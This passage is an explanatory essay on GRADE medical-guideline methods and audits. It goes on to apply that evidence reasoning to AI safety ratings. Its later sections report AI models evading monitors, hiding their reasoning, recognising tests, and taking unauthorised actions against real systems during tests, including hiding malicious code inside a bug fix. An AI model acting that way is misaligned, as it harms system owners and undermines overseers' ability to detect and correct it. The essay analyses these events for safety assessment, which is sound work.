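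If the harm instead meant losing 20 years, the break-even probabilities would fall to between 1.25% and 5%, so all these men would refuse at a 10% chance of harm. A larger possible loss can therefore support a strong recommendation, because people who disagree about the benefit can still agree on what to do. But the chance of harm matters just as much. If it were 2%, the men would again disagree about whether to refuse.

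### A regret table for testosterone

The original figures are a benefit of 0.5 years and a possible loss of 5. There are two choices and two ways things could turn out. Each cell gives the result in healthy years compared with no treatment, followed by the regret.

| Choice | Testosterone does not make the cancer spread | Testosterone makes the cancer spread | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
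| Prescribe | +0.5 (regret 0) | −4.5 (regret 4.5) | 4.5 |
| Withhold | 0 (regret 0.5) | 0 (regret 0) | 0.5 |

If the doctor withholds testosterone that would have been harmless, the patient loses the benefit, B. If the doctor prescribes it and the cancer spreads, the patient is worse off by L − B, because he still got the benefit. The panel's possible regret is nine times larger if it recommends treatment than if it recommends against it.

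*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* calls these losses regret of omission and regret of commission, and uses them to calculate how sure a doctor should be that a treatment is the right choice before giving it. The formula is 1/(1 + omission/commission), which here gives 1/(1 + 0.5/4.5), or 90%. The doctor should prescribe testosterone only if the chance that it is harmless exceeds 90%, meaning the chance of harm is below 10%.

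Feelings of regret can change that threshold. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* describes a theory in which people suffer when the option they rejected would have been better and feel some satisfaction when it would have been worse. Suppose a doctor finds harm caused by her own prescription twice as painful as the figures imply. Regret of commission becomes 9, and the highest chance of harm she will accept falls from 10% to about 5%. A panel should say whether it is counting only patients' losses or also its own discomfort at having caused them, because this can change its advice.

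### Three decision rules

So far the calculation has used one figure for the chance of harm. With weak evidence, a panel may have only a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, discusses such decisions under ambiguity, in which the decision maker can list the possibilities but cannot credibly assign probabilities to them. Three rules are common:

- Maximising expected value means choosing the action with the best average result, using a best estimate of the chance of harm.
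- Minimax regret means finding the largest possible regret for each action and choosing the action for which it is smallest.
- Maximin means finding the worst possible result of each action and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider a clinical choice between watching a patient, which is better if she is healthy, and treating her aggressively, which is better if she is ill. The doctor knows only that the chance of illness lies between a lower and an upper limit. Watching causes the most regret if the true chance is at the upper limit, and treating causes the most regret if it is at the lower limit. When the break-even probability lies inside the range, the minimax-regret choice is therefore to treat if the midpoint of the range is above break-even and to watch if it is below.

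The same method applies to testosterone, where prescribing corresponds to watching and withholding to aggressive treatment. The next table keeps the break-even probability at 10% and varies the evidence about harm. Results and regrets are now averages over many patients with the same chance of harm.

| Possible chance of harm | Best estimate | Expected value | Minimax regret | Maximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
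| 0 to 8% | 2% | Prescribe | Prescribe | Prescribe |
| 0 to 12% | 2% | Prescribe | Prescribe | Withhold |
| 0 to 30% | 2% | Prescribe | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0 to 30% | 15% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

In the second row, the worst result of prescribing is 0.5 − 0.12 × 5 = −0.1, slightly worse than no treatment, so withholding is the better choice under maximin. Prescribing is still the better choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for withholding. In the third row, the largest regret from prescribing rises to 1.0, so withholding becomes the better choice under minimax regret too.

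The best estimate is 2% in each of the first three rows, so a panel that maximises expected value gives the same advice in all three. For that panel, weaker evidence matters only if it changes the best estimate. Under minimax regret or maximin, greater uncertainty can change the advice even if the best estimate stays the same. This is one reason two panels could agree on the best estimate and the certainty rating but still disagree about what to do.

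The earlier two-by-two table is the extreme case in which the chance of harm could be anything from 0 to 100%. The midpoint is then 50%, so minimax regret favours withholding whenever the possible loss is more than twice the benefit.

### Which rule fits GRADE's exceptions?

Maximin fits the advice against testosterone but not the advice for oseltamivir. The worst possibility for a patient with avian influenza is that the drug does nothing, in which case treated patients fare no better than untreated ones and may have side effects. A panel using maximin would therefore reject the drug. With minimax regret, it would compare an unnecessary course of medicine with a death that the drug might have prevented, and recommend treatment.

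A panel using maximin can also become insensitive to evidence. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a choice between a current policy with known results and a new one that might be worse. As long as a worse result remains possible, maximin always selects the current policy, however promising the data on the new one. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) calls the rule ultra-pessimistic and prefers minimax regret, which compares each result with the best one achievable in the circumstances.

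Minimax regret is therefore the closest of the three to the rationale Andrews and colleagues give, although they do not present it as a formal rule. Its main weakness is that its advice depends on the ends of the range. A panel that raises the upper limit for testosterone from 12% to 30% reverses its advice, even if it thinks 30% very unlikely. A panel that included any harm it could imagine could justify refusing almost anything.

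Dominitz and Manski propose to soften this by giving each possibility a weight from 0 to 1 for how seriously the decision maker takes it. These weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. Suppose the panel considers three possible chances of harm: 0%, 12% and 30%. It gives the first two a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 0.4. The largest weighted regret from prescribing is then 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 from withholding, so the panel would prescribe. The weights are subjective, and Dominitz and Manski leave to future research whether decision makers would find them useful. They do not adopt a weighted version of maximin because giving a possibility more weight under that rule can lead to rejecting the action that would be best if the possibility were true.

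### Adding a third option

Regret also depends on which alternatives the panel considers. Suppose a doctor could prescribe a lower dose of testosterone with frequent tests and stop at the first sign of trouble. In this invented case, the benefit falls to 0.3 years, but if the cancer spreads, the loss is 0.6 years instead of 5.

If testosterone is harmless for this patient, monitored treatment yields 0.3 instead of the 0.5 from full treatment, a regret of 0.2. If testosterone makes his cancer spread, monitored treatment yields 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 instead of the 0 from no treatment, a regret of 0.3. Its largest regret is therefore 0.3, lower than for withholding treatment (0.5) or full treatment (4.5), so monitored treatment is now the minimax regret choice.

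Full treatment has the highest expected value if the chance of harm is below about 4.5%, monitored treatment if it is between that and 50%, and no treatment if it is above 50%. No treatment is still the maximin choice, because even monitored treatment could leave the patient slightly worse off. A panel that compared only full treatment with none might recommend strongly against testosterone and miss that, on these figures, monitored treatment was the better choice over most of the plausible range.

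## How often do panels make this exception, and is it justified?

GRADE's developers meant discordant recommendations to be rare, but most of the strong recommendations in one sample of World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines were discordant. Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, reviewed 116 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. The 43 that used GRADE contained 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong. Of those 289, 95 were based on low-certainty evidence and 65 on very low-certainty evidence, so just over 55% were discordant.

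That count does not show whether the panels were wrong, since any of the 160 discordant recommendations might fit one of the five situations. Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016) checked all of them in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*. Three reviewers, working in pairs, independently classified each recommendation using the published guideline, then settled their disagreements. The examples in this table come from Alexander's doctoral thesis, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (2015), which contains the full study.

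| Reviewers' verdict | Number of 160 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits one of the five situations | 25 (15.6%) | Where HIV is common, do not give children with tuberculosis of the lungs intermittent treatment |
| The evidence was better than the panel's rating | 33 (20.6%) | Offer couples HIV testing together, which reduced unprotected sex in a randomised trial |
| Good practice statement that needed no rating | 29 (18.1%) | Promptly separate people with tuberculosis symptoms from other patients |
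| Should have been conditional | 73 (45.6%) | Massage the uterus to treat heavy bleeding after childbirth |

The 15.6% figure understates how often the reviewers thought strong advice was warranted. In the second and third rows, they objected to the certainty rating but accepted the strong advice. Including these cases, they thought strong advice was warranted in 87 of the 160. The real problem is the other 73, which are 16% of everything WHO recommended under GRADE in those years.

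In one misrated case, the panel considered giving isoniazid, a drug that prevents tuberculosis, to children with HIV who live with someone infected with tuberculosis. The panel rated the evidence very low because nobody had run a trial in such children. The reviewers thought trials in adults applied well enough to justify a moderate rating, and a panel member later agreed.

Potential catastrophic harm was the most common of the five situations, with 10 of the 25 matches. Apparent equivalence accounted for eight and life-threatening illness for seven. But the reviewers used the wider version of the catastrophic-harm exception, and fewer cases might have qualified under the 2013 wording.

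### Good practice statements

A good practice statement is advice so plainly beneficial that nobody would run a study to test it. Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, explains that such advice usually has a large body of indirect evidence behind it, which GRADE's developers consider a waste of time to collect. One of their tests is to state the alternative and see whether it sounds absurd, as jumping out of an aeroplane without a parachute does. If a panel searches for direct evidence anyway, it finds little and rates the certainty low, which produces a discordant recommendation that looks reckless but isn't.

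Norris, who also co-wrote the WHO follow-up, sees two problems with the category itself. Cultures differ in what they find laughable, and a panel whose review finds weak evidence can relabel its advice as good practice and avoid the low rating. She would never allow a panel to change the label after seeing the evidence.

Norris also blames GRADE for some of the low ratings. The case for a screening programme may depend on a chain of evidence that the test finds the disease early and that early treatment helps. GRADE has no explicit method for rating a whole chain, except in a few special cases. Panels tend to call the evidence indirect and rate it low, even when every link is strong. Norris would rate each link and then the chain, as the US Preventive Services Task Force does for screening. She also proposes replacing good practice statements with several categories, based on whether the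 advice rests on, for example, physical laws, practical experience or human rights. Neither panels nor readers have tested her scheme.

### Audits of other guidelines

In Ireland, Chong and colleagues found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in eight national guidelines were discordant. Eighteen of the 96 had no supporting studies, so they tried to match only the other 78 to a situation. They report 55 matches in their text, but the matches in their table add up to 57. This report uses 55 (71% of the 78) because it is consistent with the 23 recommendations they list as unmatched. Most of those 23 concerned local procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

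In the Irish table, 36 of the matches were for life-threatening illness and none were for catastrophic harm. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where trials are hard to run and almost any advice concerns a threat to life. None of the guidelines stated which situation they relied on.

*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined two large American guideline producers, the American College of Cardiology with the American Heart Association, and the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Both label some recommendations "consensus based", mostly when the evidence is thin. When the evidence was weak, the heart associations made 58% of their consensus-based recommendations strong, compared with 38% of their evidence-based ones. The cancer society's figures were 32% and 27%. After allowing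 for differences between guidelines, the odds of a strong recommendation were 2.1 times higher under the consensus label for the heart associations and 2.9 times higher for the cancer society, though the second estimate is very imprecise.

Of these discordant recommendations, 208 of 232 from the heart associations and 94 of 122 from the cancer society favoured intervening. GRADE's exceptions mostly protect patients from a possible harm, whereas these panels mostly used weak evidence to promote a test or treatment.

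Only 26 of the 232 recommendations and 40 of the 122 fitted one of the five situations. Yao and colleagues call all the rest inappropriate, but they did not look for good practice statements among them. One of their examples of an inappropriate recommendation is to calculate each patient's risks from a heart-valve procedure and discuss them beforehand, which few patients would object to. They also make WHO look better than it should by comparing their totals with only the 73 WHO recommendations that should have been conditional. By their own definition, the WHO figure would be 135.

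Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, compared guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine with guidelines developed by the GRADE Working Group or its two co-chairs, Gordon Guyatt and Holger Schünemann. The next table shows these audits alongside an earlier one of the Endocrine Society that Alexander describes. The percentages are calculated from the auditors' counts.

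| Guidelines | Share of strong recommendations with weak evidence | Share of weak-evidence recommendations made strong | Discordant recommendations that fitted a situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO | 55% (160 of 289) | 53% (160 of 302) | 16% (25 of 160) |
| Endocrine Society | 59% (121 of 206) | 47% (121 of 256) | 29% (35 of 121) |
| Irish national guidelines | 64% (96 of 151) | 71% (96 of 135) | 71% (55 of the 78 checked) |
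| American heart associations | 32% (232 of 715) | 46% (232 of 504) | 11% (26 of 232) |
| American cancer society | 23% (122 of 531) | 30% (122 of 404) | 33% (40 of 122) |
| Led by GRADE's developers | 57% (104 of 184) | 15% (104 of 700) | 88% (91 of 104) |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 54% (504 of 926) | 33% (504 of 1,523) | 4% (19 of 504) |

The figure in the first column, which most auditors report first, is a poor measure of discipline. Guidelines led by GRADE's developers score about the same as WHO's because GRADE's developers had little good evidence. Only 164 of their 864 fully graded recommendations had evidence of moderate or high certainty. The second column shows how often panels made a strong recommendation when the evidence was weak. GRADE's developers did so 15% of the time and WHO panels 53% of the time. UpToDate, an electronic reference for doctors, did so in only 8% of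 cases, according to Yao and colleagues.

The last column warrants more caution. Guyatt and Schünemann helped run the WHO follow-up, and Gao and colleagues list the Beijing GRADE Centre among their affiliations. People trained in the method may more readily recognise a permitted exception in the work of others with the same training.

The newest and largest audit, *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025), covers 7,582 recommendations that 23 American medical societies issued between 2019 and 2023. Of the 2,303 strong recommendations, 73% were not backed by evidence rated strong. These include 772 with moderate evidence, which are not discordant under GRADE's definition. Another 453 (20%) had weak or very weak evidence, and 465 had no evidence or no rating, so the discordant share under that definition is between 20% and 40%.

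Qureshi and colleagues also found that the strength of recommendations matched the evidence most closely in societies that used GRADE, less closely in those with their own systems, and least closely in those that had modified GRADE. This does not prove that GRADE caused the closer match, because the societies work in different fields and some fields have better evidence than others.

### Reasons the panellists gave

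*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (Alexander, Gionfriddo and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with people who had worked on WHO guidelines about why panels had departed from the guidance. The researchers had hoped to reach 36 people from 12 guidelines, found contact details for 22 and interviewed 13. Eleven of these had chaired panels as subject experts, and the other two were WHO staff. Nobody who had chaired a panel as a methods expert took part.

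The strongest theme was distrust of conditional recommendations. One person quoted in Alexander's thesis said that such a recommendation "isn't worth the paper it is written on". Several feared that health ministries with tight budgets would fund only what was strongly recommended. Others worried that practitioners would misread a conditional recommendation or that patients in poor countries would lose access to a treatment.

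Some reasons were political. Panellists described pressure from superiors who were thinking about whether ministries could carry out the advice. They also found it awkward to make only a conditional recommendation for a treatment that doctors had been using for 15 or 20 years. In separate interviews, five experts in GRADE methods who had served on WHO panels said panellists' conflicts of interest also contributed.

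These reasons concern how people will react to the advice, not whether its benefits clearly outweigh its harms. Feasibility and acceptability belong in an Evidence-to-Decision framework, but if a panel chooses "strong" mainly to get attention, readers can no longer tell which strong recommendations reflect a clear balance of benefit and harm.

The fear that conditional recommendations will be ignored may also be exaggerated. Alexander cites an early study of how countries took up WHO advice, which found that they adopted strong recommendations more often, as they should, but also adopted a substantial number of conditional ones. He concedes that if policymakers did ignore conditional advice, an overly strong recommendation might be better than a conditional one.

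Other panellists gave reasons that were closer to GRADE's own. Some said indirect evidence had made them confident in the treatment all along, but they had rated the evidence low because they thought the rules required it. Others argued that if a treatment might help and does little harm, a panel may as well recommend it strongly. One defended uterine massage on these grounds, saying it costs nothing and causes little discomfort.

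That is a version of the low-regret argument behind the five situations, but a panel making this argument also has to ask what the recommended action would displace. The reviewers objected to uterine massage because it might delay a more effective treatment. If it did, a woman could be seriously harmed by a measure that seemed to have no downside.

### Fitting a reason afterwards

When auditors match a recommendation to one of the five situations, they show that a good reason was available, but not that the panel used it. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that they had to make assumptions that may not reflect the developers' discussions, and that they may have counted too many or too few matches.

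The auditors agreed with each other fairly well. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect), was 0.68 for the WHO follow-up and 0.74 and 0.81 for the two American producers. But two auditors can agree on which situation a recommendation resembles and both be wrong about why the panel made it. In the interviews, panel members talked about budgets, ministries and established practice.

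About 82% of the discordant WHO recommendations came with some rationale, but a published rationale may not show whether the exception was justified. One panel strongly recommended cryotherapy, which destroys abnormal tissue by freezing it, for women with precancerous changes of the cervix. It explained that the expected benefit was very high and the evidence on side effects was uncertain. Alexander could not tell whether the panel was making a judgment about values (that the side effects were unimportant) or about evidence (that they would not happen).

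A recommendation that fits none of GRADE's situations may still be good advice. The audits checked whether panels followed GRADE's guidance, not how patients fared under the recommendations. Yao and colleagues call the recommendations they judged inappropriate "probably harmful", but they did not measure harm. They do give good reasons for concern. Doctors may skip a discussion that would have led some patients to refuse the treatment, and a strong recommendation can make it harder to run the trial that would resolve the uncertainty.

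### Does GRADE justify the step to a recommendation?

These audits all take GRADE's rules as the standard, which Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018) question in *Going from evidence to recommendations*. They argue that GRADE never justifies how it gets from evidence to recommendations, and that its reliance on judgment undermines its claim to make them more transparent.

Under GRADE, a trial without proper blinding loses one level of certainty, and so does evidence that is likely to suffer from reporting bias. They argue that GRADE doesn't explain why those two flaws should reduce confidence equally, or set the level of certainty needed to act. They add that confidence reasonably depends on what people already knew. An observational study may be enough to convince a doctor who understands how a drug works, while a single large trial of an unfamiliar treatment may leave her doubtful.

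Mercuri and colleagues object to the second step mainly because benefits, harms and costs are measured on different scales, and GRADE does not explain how to combine them. Researchers also tend to study harms, costs and preferences with methods that GRADE rates low. A panel that takes the ratings seriously may therefore give these factors too little weight compared with benefits measured in trials. Mercuri and colleagues also ask how GRADE differs from the expert consensus meetings it was supposed to improve on if the result depends on the panel's judgment anyway.

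GRADE's developers conceded in their 2004 paper that the system "does not remove the need for judgment". In the WHO follow-up, Alexander, Guyatt, Schünemann and their co-authors repeat that GRADE aims to make subjective judgments explicit, not to eliminate them. This defends the method in general but does not answer the philosophers point by point.

It is a fair answer to the charge of subjectivity. Much of the criticism also addresses papers from 2004 and 2008, before the Evidence-to-Decision frameworks gave panels a place to record each judgment. The catastrophic-harm exception partly addresses the worry about harms. But the frameworks still have no rule for combining the recorded judgments, so the objection about integration still applies.

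The audits support the critics more than the developers on transparency. Mercuri and colleagues say that transparency depends on how a group explains its decision, not which system it uses. WHO's panels used GRADE, yet reviewers could not easily identify what the recommended action was being compared with in 89 of the 160 discordant recommendations. In Ireland, only four of the eight guidelines came with a completed Evidence-to-Decision framework, which GRADE provides so that panels can show their reasoning.

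### What a panel should write down

The panellists in the WHO interviews agreed that they had not made their reasoning fully explicit, and suggested that a full explanation should follow every discordant recommendation. Qureshi and colleagues think even a brief one would help. The failures that the auditors found suggest what it should contain:

- The situation the panel is relying on, with separate certainty ratings for benefit and harm, so that readers can check whether the conditions hold.
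- The alternative to the recommended action, including anything the action might delay or replace.
- The values behind the choice. GRADE's own table of the five situations states one for each, such as a high value on avoiding a possible increase in harm.
- Any practical or political reason for the strength of the advice, kept apart from the reasons about benefit and harm.

Such a note for the earlier advice against testosterone might read: "We compared testosterone with no treatment in men with prostate cancer. High-certainty evidence shows that testosterone modestly improves quality of life, and low-certainty evidence suggests it may make the cancer spread. We rely on the exception for catastrophic harm, and we value preventing that spread far more than the gain in quality of life."

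Before using an exception, a panel should check that its low rating of the evidence is right, since the WHO reviewers thought a fifth of the discordant recommendations had better evidence than the panels recognised. It should also decide whether its advice is a good practice statement before it reviews the evidence. Qureshi and colleagues suggest putting a warning in the recommendation, such as "in the absence of reliable evidence", and revising the advice as new studies appear, as some guideline groups did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

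## What changes when AI safety evidence is undercut?

A GRADE panel can lose confidence in a study without changing its own estimate of the effect. In the dabigatran scenario, the estimate was 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Suppose the panel learned that the trial's staff had recorded some deaths carelessly, with no sign that the errors favoured either drug. It might lower its certainty in the estimate from moderate to low, but 8 fewer deaths would remain its best estimate until someone ran a better trial.

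A finding that undercuts safety evidence about an AI system can make the developer less certain of its risk estimate without changing the estimate. How much certainty the developer loses depends on which conclusion the evidence supported and what else supports it.

### Re-rating the evidence

GRADE panels rate each outcome separately, so a developer should start by identifying which of its conclusions relied on the damaged evidence. One example is chain of thought, the visible reasoning a model writes while it works through a problem. Developers search this text for signs of deception or sabotage, usually with the help of another model. They rely on it heavily to judge whether a model might secretly work against them, but much less to judge whether a criminal could use the model to make a weapon, because filters and expert testing provide most of that evidence.

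Models' visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as safety evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better able to control what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first main stage of training.

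Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If the process that scores a model's answers has access to its reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it is doing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI company Anthropic's estimates of how often this exposure happened by accident. It affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three other models.

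The next step is to name the reason for lowering the rating. When training may have made a model's reasoning transcripts unreliable, the closest of GRADE's five reasons is risk of bias, because an innocent-looking transcript may reflect what training rewarded rather than what the model was doing. Many safety tests have a different weakness, indirectness, because they measure only a proxy for the real danger.

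Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one such test, which asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening done by gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. This result offers limited reassurance because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the scores are a meaningful proxy for real success and intends to drop the test.

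A proxy may still be good enough for some decisions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether each simplification in a safety case is "true enough" for the decision being made. It applies this to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. By this standard, the same test might justify a small internal trial but not putting the agent's code into the robots.

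When evidence is undercut, the developer has to ask what other evidence remains and whether it is independent. If a model's visible reasoning proves unreliable, the developer still has records of its actions, tests of its behaviour and measurements of its internal activity. But a single flaw can undermine several kinds of evidence. For example, a model that recognises tests could behave well in them while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and both would falsely reassure the developer.

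### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, periodically publishes a Risk Report under its own safety policy. One danger covered in the second report, published on 14 August 2026, is misalignment in high-stakes settings. A model with wide access to sensitive systems might take actions that irreversibly make a later global catastrophe more likely, whether or not anyone intended it to.

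Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of this danger on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably mitigate most kinds of misalignment before they caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz explains that the risk from each kind of misalignment is its probability multiplied by the expected harm if it exists and by the share of that harm that nobody prevents.

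Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two disclosures. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside firm's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.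 In all these tests, the models were intentionally run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make the change look approved.

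These incidents undercut Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misbehaviour. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, points out in a letter that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. Anthropic found those in August and identified a fourth incident, from January.

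The incidents were a reason for doubt, but they were also direct evidence that Claude models sometimes attack real targets, at least without safeguards and when someone has set them a hacking task. They are indirect evidence about ordinary use, where the conditions are different. The Next Web's claim that the new rating reflected uncertainty and not new evidence is still misleading.

Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts of the institute's test when it published the rating, so it had good reason to be unsure what they meant. For example, Mythos 5 might have believed that its target was part of a simulation. The institute examined this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, which makes that explanation less plausible.

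The higher rating did not lead to a general slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept developing new models and heavily used Mythos 5 and a more capable model, called Model 2, internally. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions never meant for release, so withholding it was not a response to the new rating.

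### The rating after August

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It kept the misalignment rating at "low" after checking how the new model affected its earlier claims.

Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine its current oversight, needed the most explanation. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without visible reasoning and 13.9% with it. The older Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor used at its release. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable for the setting with visible reasoning. Without visible reasoning, however, Mythos 5.1's success rate was almost 50% higher than Mythos Preview's, even though it faced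 a better monitor.

Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment assessment (its study of how the model tends to behave) was somewhat weaker evidence than before because staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time. Anthropic did not think this changed its overall confidence much, because several other arguments supported the same claims.

That is the right kind of reasoning, but those arguments are not fully independent. One is that severe misalignment is unlikely because Anthropic has not found it in earlier models. The incidents that went unnoticed for months weaken this argument too, because they show that Anthropic can miss serious behaviour. Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's view that a model's ability to recognise tests only partly undermines the alignment assessment.

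Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that misalignment risk "remains 'low'".

### Eleven months without filters

A separate discovery changed another rating. Anthropic uses outside vendors to hire people who rate and test its models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of the platforms these people used. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have flagged.

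The missing record resembles what GRADE calls publication bias, because unfavourable results were the least likely to reach a reviewer. A lack of warnings from these platforms would therefore not have been evidence of safety. In fact, the February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the platforms.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, which gave it some independent evidence. It used a Claude model to search every message people had sent, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

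Anthropic still changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, this rating covers known chemical and biological weapons, not new ones. The review of transcripts showed that misuse probably had not happened, but did not show that it was impossible. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

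Anthropic also thought the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undetected. This is a sensible inference even after the original fault has been fixed. The rating for known weapons remained "low, but still not negligible" in September, five months after the filters came on.

Mowshowitz uses the February revision to argue against the "very low" rating for misalignment as well. The two ratings concern different dangers, so the revision supports his view only indirectly. It shows that Anthropic can overlook a large gap for a long time, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic's models would try to do.

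### One scale, two judgments

Anthropic's labels for misalignment risk in 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a changed rating reflects more danger or less certainty.

| Date | Label | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Very low | The first Risk Report set the baseline |
| April | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | The estimate rose, but the label stayed the same |
| July | Very low | Anthropic repeated the label for Fable 5 when it released Claude Opus 5 |
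| August | Low | The label rose because of uncertainty |
| September | Low | Anthropic found no significant increase in risk from Mythos 5.1 |

The February entry comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month, the April entry from its assessment of Mythos Preview, and the July entry from its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. In April the estimated risk went up, but the label stayed the same. In August the label went up even though Anthropic thought its arguments still supported the old one. The label therefore reflects both risk and certainty, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which has changed.

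The August decision has a reasonable defence. Suppose Anthropic argues that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but there is a one in ten chance that its arguments are wrong and the true figure is 5%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. In this invented example, doubt about the arguments makes the estimate almost six times higher. Mowshowitz similarly says he would have chosen "low" because of this kind of uncertainty, even if he had broadly accepted every claim.

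If that is what Anthropic meant, "low" is its estimate after allowing for possible mistakes, and "very low" is its estimate if its arguments are sound. Both estimates are useful, but a single label can't express both. Anthropic also has no strict definitions of the labels, as far as Mowshowitz can tell. He notes that one of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the overall risk can hardly be lower than one of its parts.

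Anthropic handled a similar problem differently elsewhere in the same report. It kept its rating for the risk that AI will automate research at "low" but said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains in ability. If Anthropic had also reported its certainty separately from its rating for misalignment, it could have written "very low risk, with low certainty because we have not yet reviewed the incidents".

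Separate ratings would also clarify what could reverse the change. In September, Anthropic kept the "low" rating because the new model did not significantly increase the risk. But the rating had risen because of uncertainty about the incidents, so the relevant question was whether that uncertainty had shrunk. There was disagreement within the company from the beginning. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked Claude to review the report, and the review called the decision to raise the rating "genuinely contested".

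### Lost reassurance and evidence of harm

The panel that used GRADE's catastrophic-harm exception to recommend against testosterone had some evidence of harm, however weak. An undercutting finding removes evidence of safety without adding any evidence of harm.

If a trial finds no link between a vitamin pill and blindness, and the trial then turns out to be fraudulent, people are back where they were before the trial. The fraud isn't even weak evidence that the pill causes blindness, so if they had no reason to suspect the pill before, they have none now.

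When evidence is undercut, prior belief, meaning how likely people thought the harm was before they saw the evidence, matters a great deal. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden flaw. The model then passes a test that 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones would pass, so the chance of a flaw falls to (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 1.2%. If the developer later learns that dangerous models recognise the test and pass it as often as safe ones do, the result is no longer evidence of safety, and the chance returns to 10%.

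An undercutting finding of this kind can raise the estimate only to what it would have been without the lost evidence, while evidence of harm can raise it further. The next table repeats the calculation for three prior beliefs, then adds an incident that is five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. All the figures are invented.

| Chance of a flaw before testing | After the model passes | After the test is undercut | After the incident as well |
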